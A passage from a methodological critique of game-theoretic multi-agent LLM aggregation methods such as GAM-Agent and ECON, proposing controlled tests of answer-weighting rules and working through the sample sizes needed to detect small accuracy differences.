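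One strength of ECON and MAC-SPGG is that they were tested against majority votes as well as debate. ALIGN was compared with a vote and a reranking method. The table lists what each comparison controlled for.

| System | Majority vote tested | Closest test without the game | Most useful missing control |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAM-Agent | None in the main tables | Simple refinement; fixed weights | Equal weights in the same debates |
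| ECON | 64 answers, without worked examples | Removing parts of the system or its reward | Fixed sampling settings with the coordinator's hint |
| ALIGN | 16 ordinary samples | A principal scores the agents' submissions | Vote over the agents' own tree-search answers |
| MAC-SPGG | One vote for each of its three models | The agents without the game mechanism | The same network trained only on answer quality |

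Besides the game, ECON uses a short hint, ALIGN uses a tree search and MAC-SPGG uses better sampling settings, and each of these could also improve the answers. The Consensus Game was tested more cleanly on school mathematics, because it and the majority vote used the same sampled solutions, but it did not clearly beat the vote.

It would also be useful to compare GAM-Agent with newer multimodal systems that weight agents without giving them utilities. *WISE* (Cherian, Lohit and Peng, 2026) combines different models in a debate about images. Some models propose solutions, and others evaluate them, give feedback and assign weights. Because these weights depend on another model's evaluation of an answer, they could identify an expert that is confident but wrong, but they could also repeat the evaluator's mistakes.

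GAM-Agent's code is public, so other researchers could run such comparisons with current models. These would be useful because the published tests use models from 2024 and 2025, and the gains were smaller for stronger models. On MMBench, GAM-Agent improved Qwen2.5VL-7B by 6.4 points and the 72B version by 3.4. Part of the difference is that the larger model had fewer mistakes to correct.

### Changing only the weights

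A decisive test would apply every weighting rule to the same saved answers. Three experts would each answer a set of multiple-choice questions once, and a program would save their responses, chosen options and uncertainty scores. For each rule, the program would then choose the option with the most weight. This takes only arithmetic, so every rule would have the same token budget, and the weights would determine the answer directly, without an integrator whose output might not follow them.

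The test should include equal weights, a simple confidence rule with weights proportional to $1-U$, GAM-Agent's softmax, the full utility-derived rule with its agreement term, and log-odds weights fitted to data. To fit the log-odds rule, the researchers would use separate questions with known answers to estimate how an expert's chance of being right falls as its uncertainty rises. For example, they might find that

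$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = 2 - 3U.$$

Experts with uncertainties of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 would then be right about 80%, 62% and 40% of the time. With four options, the earlier formula for questions with several options gives an expert with uncertainty $U$ a log-odds weight of $2-3U+\log 3$. Suppose experts 2 and 3 choose the same option and expert 1 chooses another. For the full rule, the table uses the parameters and similarities from the earlier worked example.

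| Rule | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | Experts 2 and 3 |
| Simple confidence, $1-U$ | 0.533 | 0.333 | 0.133 | Expert 1 |
| GAM-Agent's softmax | 0.489 | 0.312 | 0.199 | Experts 2 and 3 |
| Full utility-derived rule | 0.258 | 0.477 | 0.266 | Experts 2 and 3 |
| Fitted log-odds | 0.521 | 0.333 | 0.146 | Expert 1 |

The choice of rule determines the answer to a question like this. All three experts agree on many other questions, so every rule gives the same result.

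The log-odds rule learns from known answers to a separate set of questions, so the other rules should use those answers too. The researchers could use the same questions to choose $\beta$ for the softmax and the strengths of the terms in the full rule. Otherwise, log-odds might do better only because it used more information.

If the softmax beat equal weights but not the simple confidence rule, the uncertainty scores would be useful, but deriving them from utilities would not help. If the full rule beat both, that would be better evidence for the game because the rule's agreement term came from the utility functions, though a designer could have added such a term without a game.

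A second stage could test the rules in a real debate. All versions would use the same prompts, critics and evidence links, and debate the same questions for the same number of rounds. *iMAD*, by Fan, Yoon and Ji, points out that debating every question wastes tokens and can overturn correct answers from a single agent, so the researchers could decide in advance which questions to debate, without using any of the competing weights. The test would also need a version with shuffled weights, a vote over independent answers and a single agent revising alone, all with the same number of tokens.

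### How many questions?

All the rules are applied to the same questions, so only questions where one rule is right and the other is wrong affect the comparison. If two rules differ in this way on 5% of questions, with the better rule right on 3% and the other right on 2%, their true accuracies differ by one percentage point.

Score each question +1 if only the better rule is right, −1 if only the other is right, and 0 otherwise. The average score is 0.01 and its variance is $0.05 - 0.01^2$, or about 0.05. Over $n$ questions, the standard error of the average is therefore

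$$\sqrt{\frac{0.05}{n}}.$$

A result is significant at the usual 5% level if the measured difference is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. To have an 80% chance of reaching that level, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in total. Setting $0.01 = 2.80\sqrt{0.05/n}$ gives

$$n = \frac{2.80^2 \times 0.05}{0.01^2} = 3{,}920.$$

Testing each rule on a different set of questions would require far more questions, roughly 14,000 per rule at about 90% accuracy, for the same chance of detecting a one-point difference.

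The required number of questions also depends on the assumption that the rules differ in correctness on 5% of questions, which a small pilot study could check. If they differed on 10%, the test would need 7,840 questions. Comparing the utility-derived rule with three alternatives also makes a significant result by chance more likely. A standard correction divides the 5% significance level by three, which raises the requirement from 3,920 questions to about 5,200.

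For V\*Bench's 191 questions, the same calculation gives a smallest detectable difference of about 4.5 points. Detecting a half-point lead like GAM-Agent's over DebUnc on that benchmark would take about 15,700 questions.
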